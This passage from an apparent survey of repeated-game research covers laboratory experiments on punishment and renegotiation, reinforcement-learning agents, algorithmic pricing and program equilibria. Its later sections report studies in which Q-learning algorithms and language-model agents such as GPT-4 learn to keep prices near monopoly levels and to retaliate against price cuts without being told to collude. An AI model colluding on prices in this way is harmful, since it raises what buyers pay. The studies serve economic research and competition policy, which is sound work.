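A laboratory session can't go on forever, so experimenters usually end the game at random. After each round, a computer continues the game with a fixed probability. This probability serves as δ, since hardly anyone cares whether they earn a dollar now or ten minutes later. With a probability of 3/4, a game lasts four rounds on average. When a game ends, subjects start a new one with someone else, so experimenters can watch them learn.

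Experimenters can also produce a δ of 3/4 by guaranteeing the first several rounds and cutting the payoffs by a quarter each round. The games then last longer, but the theory predicts the same behaviour because δ has not changed. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several methods, however, and found that at the same δ, subjects defect more and use grim trigger less when they expect a longer game.

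### The risk of cooperating alone

Grim trigger is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma when δ is at least 1/3, but so is permanent defection. A player who starts by cooperating takes a risk, because the other may have settled on defection. Suppose a player believes that the other will follow grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defect. Following grim trigger is then worth 2*p* − (1 − δ)(1 − *p*) on average, and always defecting is worth 3(1 − δ)*p*. Grim trigger is the better choice if

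*p* ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

The next table gives this minimum, and also what it would be if a lone cooperator got −3 instead of −1:

| δ | Minimum *p* if a lone cooperator gets −1 | Minimum *p* if a lone cooperator gets −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 15% |

Grim trigger is an equilibrium in both columns if δ is at least 1/3, regardless of the lone cooperator's payoff. But that payoff affects how confident a player must be that the other will also play grim trigger before trying it. When the minimum confidence required is below 50 per cent, game theorists call grim trigger risk-dominant over permanent defection.

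The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette tested whether this matters in an experiment published in 2011. Two defectors got 25 points each, a lone defector 50 and a lone cooperator 12. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48, and δ was either 1/2 or 3/4, which made six versions of the game. The thresholds follow from these payoffs:

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | δ at which grim trigger becomes an equilibrium | δ at which it becomes risk-dominant |
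|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

As subjects gained experience, they cooperated at high rates only in versions where grim trigger was risk-dominant, and not in all of those. With a payoff of 32 and a δ of 3/4, for example, cooperation was an equilibrium but did not become common. In 2018 Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from many such experiments and similarly found that cooperation is more common where it can be an equilibrium, but that most subjects cooperate only if it is worthwhile even when they have considerable doubt that the other player will cooperate.

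The folk theorem leaves open which of the many equilibria people will reach, and these results partly answer that question. They also suggest that players need a higher δ in practice than subgame perfection requires. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* cites experiments in which changing the lone cooperator's payoff affected cooperation, as this account predicts. It also studies letting players move in turn and letting them talk, each of which makes cooperating less risky without changing the payoffs or δ.

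In the experiments in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, subjects reported what they expected the other player to do. Those who used different strategies held different beliefs, and most chose strategies that made sense given their beliefs. Subjects tended to underestimate how many others used uncooperative strategies. In games with a known last round, this optimism helps explain why cooperation unravels slowly, when backward induction predicts that it should collapse at once.

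### Working out which punishments people use

A player's actions do not always reveal the player's strategy. Two subjects who cooperate in every round might both be following grim trigger, or tit for tat, or a plan to cooperate whatever happens. The difference appears only after a defection. Suppose a subject's partner defects once, in round two:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
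|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner's actions** | C | D | C | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit for tat | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Repentance punishment | C | C | D | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |

Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish two ways to identify subjects' strategies. One is to infer them from actions. The researcher lists candidate strategies, assumes that each subject follows one of them with occasional mistakes, and estimates the share of subjects using each strategy by finding the shares that make the recorded choices most likely. If subjects follow their strategy 90 per cent of the time, a subject's choices of C, C, D, C, C are 81 times as likely under tit for tat as under grim trigger, which would require two mistakes.

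The other way to learn subjects' strategies is to ask for them. Reinhard Selten proposed in the 1960s that subjects should write down complete strategies, and later experiments have ranged from offering a short list of strategies to giving subjects much more freedom. This method reveals threats that subjects never have to carry out, but it may also lead them to think about contingencies they would otherwise have ignored.

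In a 2019 study, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked subjects to specify their strategies and also estimated strategies from round-by-round choices. Most of the specified strategies were always defect, tit for tat or grim trigger. The estimates recovered these strategies fairly well, but only under certain conditions.

Many people use conditional punishments of the kind the theory describes. But tit for tat generally fails Selten's test of subgame perfection, so its popularity suggests that subjects do not hold their threats to that standard.

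### Looking for repentance

It is hard to say how often people use repentance punishments because, as the table above shows, an injured party using one makes the same choices as a player of tit for tat. Only the offender's behaviour after the punishment distinguishes the two strategies.

Researchers will miss this difference if their candidate strategies omit repentance. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 estimates used six strategies: always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger, tit for tat, a trigger with two rounds of punishment, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Players who followed the repentance strategy would mostly have been classified as playing tit for tat. Strategies that depend only on the previous round cannot represent repentance, because a round in which one player cooperated and the other defected may have been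 a new offence or the completion of a punishment, and only earlier rounds can show which.

*Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* (Helland and Hovi, 2008) reports a less direct test, using a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Models of environmental treaties often require that agreements be renegotiation-proof. In this game, that requirement leads to the odd predictions that more players will cooperate when contributing costs more, and that the number who cooperate will not depend on group size.

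A simplified example shows how such predictions can arise. Let each contribution cost the contributor *c* and bring *b* to everyone in the group, and let *k* players agree to contribute. If one of them cheats, the offender must contribute alone for a round while the other *k* − 1 stop. Each of those others gets *b* during the punishment and would get *kb* − *c* after a pardon. They will therefore insist on the punishment only if

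*b* ≥ *kb* − *c*, or *k* ≤ 1 + *c*/*b*.

The agreement must also be better than no contributions, so *k* must exceed *c*/*b*. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 3.5, exactly four players can cooperate, whether the group has five members or fifty. If *c* rises to 5.5, six players can cooperate, because punishers then save more by not contributing.

Helland and Hovi designed their experiment to match the model's assumptions closely, and found very little support for either prediction. This result counts against using renegotiation-proofness to predict how many people will cooperate in a group. It is weaker evidence about pairs, where the repentance plan allows both players to cooperate and nobody has to work out who should stay outside the agreement.

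### Mistakes and noisy signals

Punishments matter more when players cannot avoid triggering them. In an experiment that Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber reported in 2012, a computer sometimes reversed the action a subject had chosen. In the main versions this happened with probability 1/8, and the other player saw only the result. If two subjects both tried to cooperate, the first reversal would come after about four rounds on average, and grim trigger would then end their cooperation for good.

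Most successful subjects avoided this. In the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The strategies that earned the most were lenient, meaning that subjects using them did not retaliate after a single defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that subjects tried to return to cooperation after punishing. Shorter punishments had a similar advantage over grim trigger in the earlier made-up calculation about accidental defections.

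Noise can affect what players see as well as what they do. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) kept the payoffs fixed and varied what subjects saw of their partner's past actions. Subjects saw either the exact actions, a noisy signal that both players shared, or a noisy signal that only they received. They sustained cooperation in all three cases, but their strategies were more complicated and more lenient when the signals were noisy.

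A lenient player can be exploited by a partner. In an earlier experiment with public signals, *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Frechette, 2009) found that subjects earned less as the noise increased. They earned less than the maximum the theory allows when there was little noise, but more than that maximum when there was a lot, which suggests that some of them passed up chances to exploit a partner who could hardly have detected it. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) extend this work with correlated public signals.

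Players may have less need to guess at each other's intentions when they can communicate. Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, studied games with errors in which subjects could send each other simple messages. Communication increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high, but reduced it when they were lower. It seems to help people who already have a selfish reason to cooperate, but not to replace that reason.

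### Paying to punish

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people can punish by ceasing to cooperate. In a 2008 experiment, Dreber and colleagues let some subjects choose in each round whether to cooperate, defect or pay 1 to make the other player lose 4. These subjects cooperated more than those without the third option, but they earned no more on average, because the punishments offset the gains from cooperation. Those who earned the most rarely paid to punish.

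This correlation does not prove that punishing reduced earnings, since a subject who met many defectors would have earned less anyway and had more occasions to punish. But the comparison between the groups shows that giving subjects an extra way to punish does not necessarily make cooperation more profitable.

Longer games can produce a better result. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite an experiment by Simon Gächter and colleagues, also from 2008, in which fixed groups interacted for 50 rounds and the chance to punish raised both cooperation and earnings. They point out that each player had only one opportunity to punish per round and did so anonymously, so a punished player could not tell whom to retaliate against. Outside the laboratory, people who punish often risk revenge.

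### Letting players talk after an offence

Two teams have tested the central claim of renegotiation theory, that talk after an offence undermines the threats made before it. They used two-round games like the earlier example with second-round payoffs of 3 or 1. In these games, the theory predicts that players who can talk between the rounds will not cooperate in the first.

*Credible Communication and Cooperation* (Andersson and Wengström, 2012) partly supports this. When subjects could talk only before the game, sending or receiving a message made them more likely to cooperate. When they could also talk between the rounds, messages sent before the game had significantly less effect. *Bargaining and Communication in Games* (Andersson, 2008), which contains an earlier account of the experiment, adds that subjects cooperated less in the first round when they could talk again before the second.

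Cooper and Kühn found the opposite. Their subjects set a low, medium or high price in each of two rounds. If both chose the high price in the first round, each got 60 points, but a player who switched to the medium price got 114. In the second round, both choosing low, both choosing medium and both choosing high were all equilibria, worth 30, 90 and 120 points to each player. The totals show how harsh a punishment had to be:

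| First round | Second round | Player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose high | Both choose high | 180 |
| Player cheats with medium | Both choose low | 144 |
| Player cheats with medium | Both choose medium | 204 |
| Player cheats with medium | Both choose high (a pardon) | 234 |

Only the harshest punishment deters cheating, and the injured party also loses 90 points by using it. No one can get more than 120 points in the second round, so the injured party cannot gain by punishing, whereas it does gain under repentance.

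Subjects played this game 20 times, each time with a new partner. In the first ten games nobody could talk, and collusion collapsed. By the tenth, 86 per cent chose the low price in the first round. Cooper and Kühn then allowed different kinds of communication in different sessions:

| Communication from the eleventh game on | Collusion in the first round | Cheated players who still chose high in the second round |
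|---|---|---|
| Proposals for the first round only | Rose, then almost disappeared | 9% |
| Set messages, including a plan for punishment | Rose, then fell to 12% | 33% |
| Free chat before the game | Fell, then recovered to 72% | 45% |
| Free chat before the game and between rounds | High and steady throughout | 65% |

The group that could renegotiate punished the least and colluded the most. As the theory predicted, players usually tried to renegotiate after one of them had cheated. In 89 per cent of these cases, somebody proposed that both choose the high price in the second round, and 64 per cent of those pairs then did so. Cheating was therefore profitable, by an average of 35 points in the fifteenth and sixteenth games, but most subjects did not cheat.

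### Why talk helped in one experiment and hurt in the other

Cooper and Kühn attribute the difference to rebukes. Of the subjects whose partner cheated them, 73 per cent told the partner off, often harshly. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". The injured party loses nothing by sending a rebuke, so has no reason to withhold it, and no later agreement can take it back. If people dislike being rebuked, a rebuke is therefore a punishment that survives renegotiation.

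Andersson and Wengström's subjects could send only a limited range of messages, so they could not insult each other. Cooper and Kühn ran a follow-up in which subjects could renegotiate with set messages, and renegotiation neither raised nor lowered collusion. This fits their explanation, although collusion with set messages was already collapsing without renegotiation, so renegotiation could not have reduced it much further.

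The evidence that rebukes deter cheating is indirect. Cooper and Kühn divide the 76 subjects in the renegotiation sessions into 56 who never received a rebuke, who broke 2 per cent of their agreements, and 20 who did, who broke 49 per cent. Rebukes were usually a response to cheating, so the division itself produces much of this gap. After being rebuked, subjects cheated slightly more often, in 52 per cent of cases. If rebukes deterred cheating, they therefore did so among subjects who never received one. Injured players who sent a rebuke were also more likely to punish with a lower price (42 per cent, against 22 per cent of those who sent none), so subjects who feared a rebuke also had reason to fear a lower price.

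Free conversation improved threats as well. Among subjects who could chat only before the game, those who received an explicit threat were about 26 percentage points less likely to cheat, controlling for other messages. All of these threats named the low price. Subjects who had to pick from set messages made explicit threats more often, but 90 per cent of these named the medium price. That price leaves a cheater with 204 points, compared with 180 under the low price, and threatening it had no visible effect. Many subjects apparently understood that they needed a punishment but didn't work out how harsh it had to be.

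Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, studied communication in repeated games with a random end. Talking before the first round produced very high cooperation at the start. This was enough to keep cooperation high when subjects could see each other's actions, but with noisy signals they needed to keep talking. Each further conversation also gave them a chance to renegotiate, but this did not reduce cooperation. That need not contradict the theory, because Dvorak and Fehrler show that the game has renegotiation-proof equilibria when players can see each other's actions or share a public signal.

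Making communication expensive seems to stabilise agreements, as Barbara McCutcheon's argument about antitrust law suggests. Andersson's thesis describes an experiment on price-setting duopolies in which messages were free, cheap or expensive. When messages cost money, subjects sent fewer of them, charged significantly higher prices and kept their agreements better. However, the results do not support McCutcheon's explanation that the cost protects punishments from renegotiation.

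### People who do not ask

Renegotiation theory assumes that players propose a change whenever they would gain from it. Krupka, Leider and Jiang (2021), in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, tested this in a game that subjects played only once. The first player decided whether to trust the second, who could promise to take a costly action that would probably earn the first player $10. Chance then determined how costly the action was. In some sessions, a second player with a high cost got an unexpected opportunity to ask the first to bear half of the extra cost.

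Asking carried no financial risk, since a refusal left the payoffs unchanged and the other player could not retaliate. Yet only about half of the players asked. Those who felt they should keep their promise in any case were the least likely to ask. Krupka and colleagues suggest that they preferred not to ask because a refusal would have made keeping the promise feel less worthwhile. Players whose request succeeded were nearly 35 per cent more likely to act as promised.

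In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, by contrast, nearly nine in ten pairs discussed a pardon. One likely reason is that a pardon was worth up to 90 points to each side, whereas Krupka's players had to ask someone else to take on part of their cost. People may be more willing to renegotiate when both sides plainly gain, the case that worried Farrell and Maskin.

### Small stakes and student subjects

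A subject in Cooper and Kühn's experiment who cheated and escaped punishment gained 54 points, or about 42 cents. The prospect of an angry message may deter someone from cheating for 42 cents but not for a year's profits. Cooper and Kühn mention other reasons for caution about applying the results to companies. Companies may select a different mix of people, and managers may regard breaking a promise to a rival as part of the game, as poker players regard bluffing. Managers also answer to colleagues, whose opinion may matter more to them than a competitor's. Still, the members of the Sugar Institute had far more at stake than the subjects, and they too used regular meetings to confront cheats without agreeing to drop punishments.

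Even among students, the readiness to punish varies by country. Davies and Fafchamps (2021), in *When no bad deed goes punished*, had students in Ghana and the United Kingdom play employers and workers over several rounds. The employer offered a wage, and the worker then chose how hard to work. British employers cut their offers after poor work, and their workers responded by working harder. Ghanaian employers did not cut their offers, and their workers often did little.

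## Punishment learned by reinforcement learning agents

Researchers can stage a defection against a computer program and see how it responds, or read its whole strategy, whereas they usually have to infer how a human subject would respond to a defection that never happened. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have earned the highest rewards. Nobody programs it to punish, so any punishment it uses comes from training.

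### Why independent learners defect

The simplest way to train two agents is to let each learn independently, treating the other as a fixed part of its environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 3 whenever the other cooperates and loses 1 whenever it cooperates. Cooperating therefore benefits a player only if it makes the other more likely to cooperate later.

Suppose the other agent reacts only to the last round, and that cooperation raises its probability of cooperating in the next round by *g*. Cooperating costs 1 now and brings an expected 3*g* one round later, so it pays if

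3δ*g* > 1.

At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner's *g* is above 0.37. Tit for tat has a *g* of 1, but an untrained agent acts more or less at random, so its *g* is close to 0 and its partner learns to defect. The partner is equally unresponsive at first, so the agent learns to defect too. Neither develops the conditional behaviour that would make cooperation worthwhile for the other.

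*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) demonstrated this drift in a prisoner's dilemma where players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Over 50 training runs with δ = 0.96, independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff from permanent mutual defection.

### Two early methods for producing reciprocity

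Later methods build on the first attempts to prevent this drift. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built a version of tit for tat for games too complex for cooperation to be a single action. They trained one fully cooperative policy and one defecting policy, then switched between them to encourage the other player to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues object that this reciprocity comes from the designers' rule and not from learning.

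Their own method, LOLA, which they presented at a conference in 2018, makes each agent take account of how the other will learn. Let θ₁ be the numbers that determine agent 1's policy, and let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected discounted payoffs. At each step, agent 1 changes its policy by

α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to the policies of agents 1 and 2, and α and η are step sizes. An independent learner uses only the first term, which raises its own payoff against the other agent's current policy. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from changes in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns. Agent 1 therefore moves towards policies that lead agent 2 to learn to cooperate.

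The average payoffs per round show that each agent does better by using LOLA, whichever method the other uses:

| Payoff to an agent that uses | Against an independent learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA agents learned tit for tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for independent learners. In the Coin Game, an agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is the other agent's colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, while independent learners took coins regardless of colour. This share fell to about 60 per cent when LOLA agents had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

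The punishment that LOLA agents usually learn is not credible, because a victim facing tit for tat does better by forgiving a defection (an average of −1 with these payoffs and δ = 0.96) than by retaliating (−1.47). LOLA rewards a policy for steering the other agent's learning, without testing whether retaliation benefits the victim once a defection has happened. These agents also remember only one round, which is too little for the repentance punishment.

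LOLA is also inconsistent, because each agent assumes the other is an independent learner even when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

### From shaping the opponent to inferring its strategy

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) replaced LOLA's second derivatives with a simpler rule. An action's advantage is how much better its result is than the agent's average in the same situation. Advantage Alignment encourages actions that benefit the other player when the agent's own recent advantages have been positive, and discourages such actions when those advantages have been negative.

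Duque and colleagues tested the method in Commons Harvest, where seven agents gather apples from six shared patches. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. The best agent from ten training runs reached a normalised score of 1.63 per copy, well above every method the researchers compared it with. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same rule to language models, which had learned to defect when trained independently.

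This success is only partly due to reciprocity. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), a common way of estimating advantages gives the method a strong initial bias towards cooperation. A high score may therefore reflect agents that start out cooperative as well as agents that have learned to punish defection.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents learned to cooperate with each other in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma without any special rule for shaping others. They played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, and had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its behaviour. When Weis and colleagues revealed the opponent's identity at the start, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended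 in mutual defection.

Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to three steps:

1. Varied opponents teach an agent to find the best reply during a game.
2. Another agent can exploit this by rewarding cooperation just enough to keep it going while taking the larger share, which game theorists call extortion.
3. Two agents that both try to extort each other push each other towards cooperation.

Unlike the players in a commitment race, these agents keep adapting, so they can end up cooperating even after their demands clash. Their cooperation cannot be subgame perfect, since the game has a known last round. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as an approximation of an endless game because their small networks do not exploit the ending.

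### A price war between algorithms

Firms already use software to set prices, so learned punishment also matters for competition policy. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two algorithms compete in a simulated market, using a method called Q-learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the last round. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round, the algorithm updates one entry:

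new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new situation),

where α is now the learning rate. The algorithms also try random prices, less and less often as training goes on. With δ = 0.95, they ended up with about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over the one-shot equilibrium.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other responded by charging about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. (The one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93.) Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and typically reduced the deviating algorithm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent.

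This resembles a stick-and-carrot punishment, but the punishment is milder and cooperation returns gradually. Grim trigger never appeared. Algorithms that experiment would soon set it off by accident and then be stuck with low prices.

Two further results suggest that the high prices depend on the ability to punish. With a low δ of 0.35, the algorithms kept only 16 per cent of the extra profit. They also earned little more than in the one-shot equilibrium when they had no memory of past prices.

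### Threat or habit

Calvano and colleagues checked whether each algorithm was playing a best response to the other. On the path the algorithms actually followed, both played best responses in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 per cent. But the algorithms "very rarely" played a subgame perfect equilibrium, because their responses after other histories were often not optimal.

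Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from 1,024 trained pairs of algorithms. They confirmed that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. They then computed the best plan against each algorithm's fixed strategy, allowing for repeated deviations. These plans raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and both algorithms were already playing a best response in only one pair.

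The one-shot deviation principle implies that if a plan of this kind is profitable, some single deviation must be profitable after some history. A test that stages one cut from the usual prices can miss that deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute their disagreement with Calvano and colleagues mainly to this difference in the deviations tested. Training also seems to matter. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until the agents' strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain fell to 10.4 per cent.

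Other tests suggest that the algorithms have learned a habit that fits one particular partner:

- When one algorithm raised its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its own, much as it did after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had found the same. A strict rule could punish every departure, but punishing a price rise does nothing to deter undercutting.
- Facing a program that used grim trigger and began by cooperating, 77 per cent of the algorithms undercut it within four rounds and so lost its cooperation for good.
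- When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from different training runs, with learning switched off, the price premium over the one-shot equilibrium fell by 80 per cent.

The price war deters a simple price cut, but the algorithms' strategies are not subgame perfect, and in most of these pairs they are not even a Nash equilibrium. High prices last partly because the algorithms stop experimenting before they discover profitable deviations.

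Credible punishment is nevertheless possible for such algorithms. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that Q-learning can, with high probability, stay close to the payoffs of a subgame perfect equilibrium with limited memory if every deviation from that equilibrium strictly lowers the deviator's payoff. This does not imply that ordinary training will find such an equilibrium.

### Whether the algorithms would skip the price war

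Both algorithms lose profit during the price war, so two firms that could talk would want to skip it. The algorithms' short memory would make this easy. If both returned to their usual prices in the round after a cut, their next decisions would depend only on those prices, and collusion would continue.

The two algorithms do not renegotiate the punishment, because neither can propose doing so and each one's table prescribes a low price after a price cut. An algorithm that raised its price alone could provoke another price war. The punishment survives because the algorithms have no way to renegotiate, although it would fail the test of weak renegotiation-proofness.

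*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that after one round of punishment, the algorithms match each other's price and then both move to a slightly higher one, repeating this until they are back at the high prices they started from. This recovery looks a little like an agreement, since it works only if both raise their prices. But the steps are part of the strategy the algorithms learned, so they are not renegotiation, which would replace that strategy with another.

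### High prices without punishment

Critics also doubt that real firms' algorithms would learn to collude in this way. At one typical setting, training took an average of 850,000 rounds, or years of trading even if each lasted only a few minutes. Firms could train their algorithms in advance, but Calvano and colleagues found that the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent when trained algorithms were given new partners. With further learning, it recovered almost to the old level in less than a tenth of the original time. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

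High prices can also be a by-product of how the algorithms learn. A standard Q-learner updates only the value of the price it has just charged. If two algorithms last tried low prices at the same time, both assign low prices a low value, which they do not correct while they charge high prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that this can keep prices high even when no punishment is possible. It also explains why Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that collusion disappears if the algorithms update every price's value in each round, using the profit that price would have earned.

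*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that algorithms without memory collude more when the two firms change their prices at the same time, and hardly at all when the firms' price changes rarely coincide.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices require neither a threat nor a mistake. In their model, one firm adopts a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best fixed price would have. The second firm then chooses fixed probabilities for its prices and never reacts to its rival.

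For example, suppose that buyers will pay up to 1 and choose the cheaper seller. The second firm can draw its price at random between 0.37 and 1, with probabilities chosen so that the first firm earns almost the same at every price in that range, but slightly more at the highest. The first firm learns to charge almost 1. Each firm then earns about 0.37 per round, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average, although competition would have driven the price close to zero.

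Neither firm's algorithm contains a threat, so there is no punishment to renegotiate. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a pair of algorithms can even be a Nash equilibrium when the firms choose them simultaneously. Learning still acts partly as a threat, because the first firm would learn to undercut the second if the second always charged slightly less than 1.

### Language models that set prices

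Language models can set prices without long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices rose above the one-shot equilibrium under both prompts. One prompt brought profits close to the monopoly level, while the other, which mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales volume, led to less extreme prices. Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

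The agents wrote about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their pricing, Fish and colleagues reset the market to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against a price war. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Agents also tended to charge less after a rival had charged less, which is consistent with punishment.

Even a firm that cares only about current profit follows part of a rival's price cut. To distinguish punishment from this response, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent, and compared the two versions. GPT-5.2 matched the cut in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have followed about 37 per cent of it. However, only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and the test did not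 clearly show that cheating was unprofitable. Without special training or instructions to punish, none of the other language models tested punished the cut, although some wrote about price wars or retaliation.

Tran and Yu also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals and then paired it with a copy of itself. In the first run of each kind, they found:

| Rival during training | Price level with its copy (0 = one-shot equilibrium, 1 = monopoly) | Share of a 10% cut that the copy follows | Does cutting the price pay? |
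|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of itself | 0.06 | 0% | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit for tat | 1.17 | 0% | Yes |
| A rival that often cheats | 1.16 | 100% | No |

The model trained against tit for tat learned to avoid punishment but not to punish, so it could not sustain high prices against a rival that cheated. The model trained against the cheater learned to match price cuts because matching was immediately profitable. As a side effect, matching deters a copy of the model from making large cuts. Only four of nine such runs produced pairs in which a 10 per cent cut was matched and unprofitable. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

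A costly price war, a harsher response than matching, would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds. Early in a game, it would also have earned the model more than matching did. The model tried such a war only 5 to 23 times per run, in about 40,000 responses to cheating, and never learned it. In theory, a sufficient reward makes a player willing to punish, but a learning agent must also try the punishment often enough to discover the reward.

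Language models could in principle negotiate a pardon in words, but the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment could communicate only through prices. In a separate trading game, Tran and Yu let agents based on another model, Qwen3-8B, send one message per round. Most messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no agent responded when another deviated. The agents therefore had no punishment to renegotiate.

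## Repeated play compared with commitment among AI agents

Players in a repeated game use threats of punishment in place of a contract that nobody can enforce. People who build AI agents may be able to make such contracts enforceable by letting agents read each other's code, hand their decisions to a trusted program, or accept agreements that a computer carries out automatically. In the prisoner's dilemma, these commitments can produce cooperation in a single round, however impatient the players are. The threat of punishment does not have to be credible in Selten's sense, because the punisher can no longer choose whether to carry it out.

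Repeated play doesn't require an enforcer, and the agents can keep their code private. They can also change a plan that turns out badly, but this means they can call off punishments too.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, as in the earlier example of renegotiating programs, the players submit programs that read each other. If neither player could gain by submitting a different program, the pair is a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

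The simplest cooperative program checks whether the other program is an exact copy of itself and cooperates only if it is. If both players submit this program in Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma, each gets 2. A player who instead submits a program that defects gets 0, because the other player's program then defects too.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this method requires access to the full source code and very careful coordination on one exact program. Two programs that behave identically but differ by a single space would defect against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a sturdier program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

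Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a statement is provable if it provably follows from its own provability. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both will find it and cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that the proof exists.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program uses simulation instead of proof. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it, and does the same. The random cooperation ensures that two such programs do not go on simulating each other without end. If the other program cooperates with probability *q*, its owner expects

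3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

At ε = 0.05, a program that always defects earns 0.15 and one that always cooperates earns 2. Cooperating earns more whenever ε is below 2/3, which means 1 − ε is above 1/3. This is the same threshold that δ has to reach in the repeated game.

These threats work because the owners cannot change their programs after submitting them. If the owners could submit new programs after seeing that the old ones were about to defect, the threats would be open to renegotiation. Commitment does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Mutual defection is still a program equilibrium, and Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, so unequal outcomes are possible too.

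Most of this theory assumes short programs that a computer can analyse exactly, and large neural networks don't fit that description. Language models can at least read such programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that the best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about code in these games. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. An approximate interpreter can be wrong about what the other program will do, which weakens the guarantee.

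### Watching simulations of one's own game

Kovarik and colleagues study a set-up between program games and repeated play. Two agents face a game that they will really play only once. Before they act, a device may show them a simulation of themselves in the same situation. It works as follows:

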